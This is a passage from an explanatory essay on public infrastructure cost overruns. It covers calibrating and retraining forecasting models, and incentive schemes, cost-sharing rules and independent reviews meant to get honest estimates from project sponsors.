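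In principle, training on outcomes can prevent this. If projects with a forecast of 80 cost 80 on average, and the same is true of every other forecast, choosing projects by their forecasts causes no systematic overrun. A correct average over all projects is not enough. A model with limited data won't match average costs exactly at every forecast, and the match may no longer hold when sponsors change their behaviour.

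The ministry can check the model's forecasts by taking the fifth of test projects with the lowest forecasts and comparing those forecasts with actual costs. If the forecasts average 80 and the costs average 90, the ministry should raise forecasts in that range by an eighth before ranking the projects again.

Selection also affects retraining, because the ministry gets outcomes only for projects that get built. If it refitted the model only to the projects it chose, the model would add an eighth to every forecast, including those that were already right. The ministry should therefore keep the forecasts for rejected projects and look up the projects' costs if they later go ahead with other funding.

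### Incentives for honest estimates

Refitting the model takes the least effort of the remedies and deals well with gradual changes in prices or building methods. But it works slowly because outcomes are known only years later, and a sponsor who responds to each new uplift can adjust its estimates before the next refit. Britain took 16 years to replace its first set of uplifts.

A ministry can also collect the sponsor's estimate before showing the model's figure. This takes almost no effort and stops people from copying the forecast or starting from it and adjusting too little. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced estate agents visited a house and valued it. The researchers varied the listing price by up to 11% in either direction, which changed the valuations, although the agents insisted that they had ignored it. Hiding the model's figure should therefore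 preserve more of what estimators know independently, but a sponsor can still submit 80 because they expect an uplift.

Paying estimators for accuracy gives them a reason to report what they believe, provided that the ministry uses a proper scoring rule. If it rewards them only for avoiding overruns, they will pad their estimates. If only the best of 20 estimators wins a prize, one who expects a cost of 100 may submit 130, because a figure close to everyone else's is unlikely to come first. An estimator who also manages the project can earn the reward by spending exactly the forecast amount. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend rewards for realistic estimates, and even criminal penalties for the worst misstatements, but little direct evidence supports these proposals. A small bonus paid in ten years is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of getting a project approved now.

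Making sponsors share overruns directly reduces that benefit. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a British proposal that sets an allowance equal to half the uplift. A local authority would pay at least half of any overrun within the allowance and all of any overrun beyond it. If a road will cost 115 and the uplift is 15%, an authority that submits an estimate of 100 gets a budget of 115 and has no overrun. An authority that submits 80 gets a budget of 92 and an allowance of 6, and overruns by 23. It pays at least 3 of the first 6 and all of the remaining 17, so understating the estimate by 20 costs it at least 20.

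This works only if the authority believes that the ministry will make it pay. A poor authority may be unable to pay, and a minister may prefer a bailout to an unfinished road. Requiring permission for overruns is even weaker. The Sydney Opera House needed an amendment to its Act of Parliament for every 10% increase in the budget, and its costs rose anyway. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also want private investors to provide at least a third of the capital, without a government guarantee, though the privately financed Channel Tunnel still cost twice the forecast.

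Independent review is the best supported of these remedies. In Norway, the finance ministry chooses the reviewers and excludes any consultant who has already worked on the project. Odeck and colleagues compared cost overruns on road projects of different sizes before and after the reviews began. For projects under 50 million kroner, which were too small for review, the average overrun hardly changed, from 10.9% to 11.4%. Projects above 100 million went from an average of 9.4% over to 3.8% under. Only the largest of these had a review, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes in how the authorities handled large projects.

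Reviews cost money and take time, which is one reason Norway requires them only for large projects. They also have to be thorough. The ministry in charge of the Copenhagen–Ringsted line commissioned an outside review, but Rigsrevisionen found that the review didn't cover the budget in enough detail, and several errors went unnoticed until after Parliament had approved the project.
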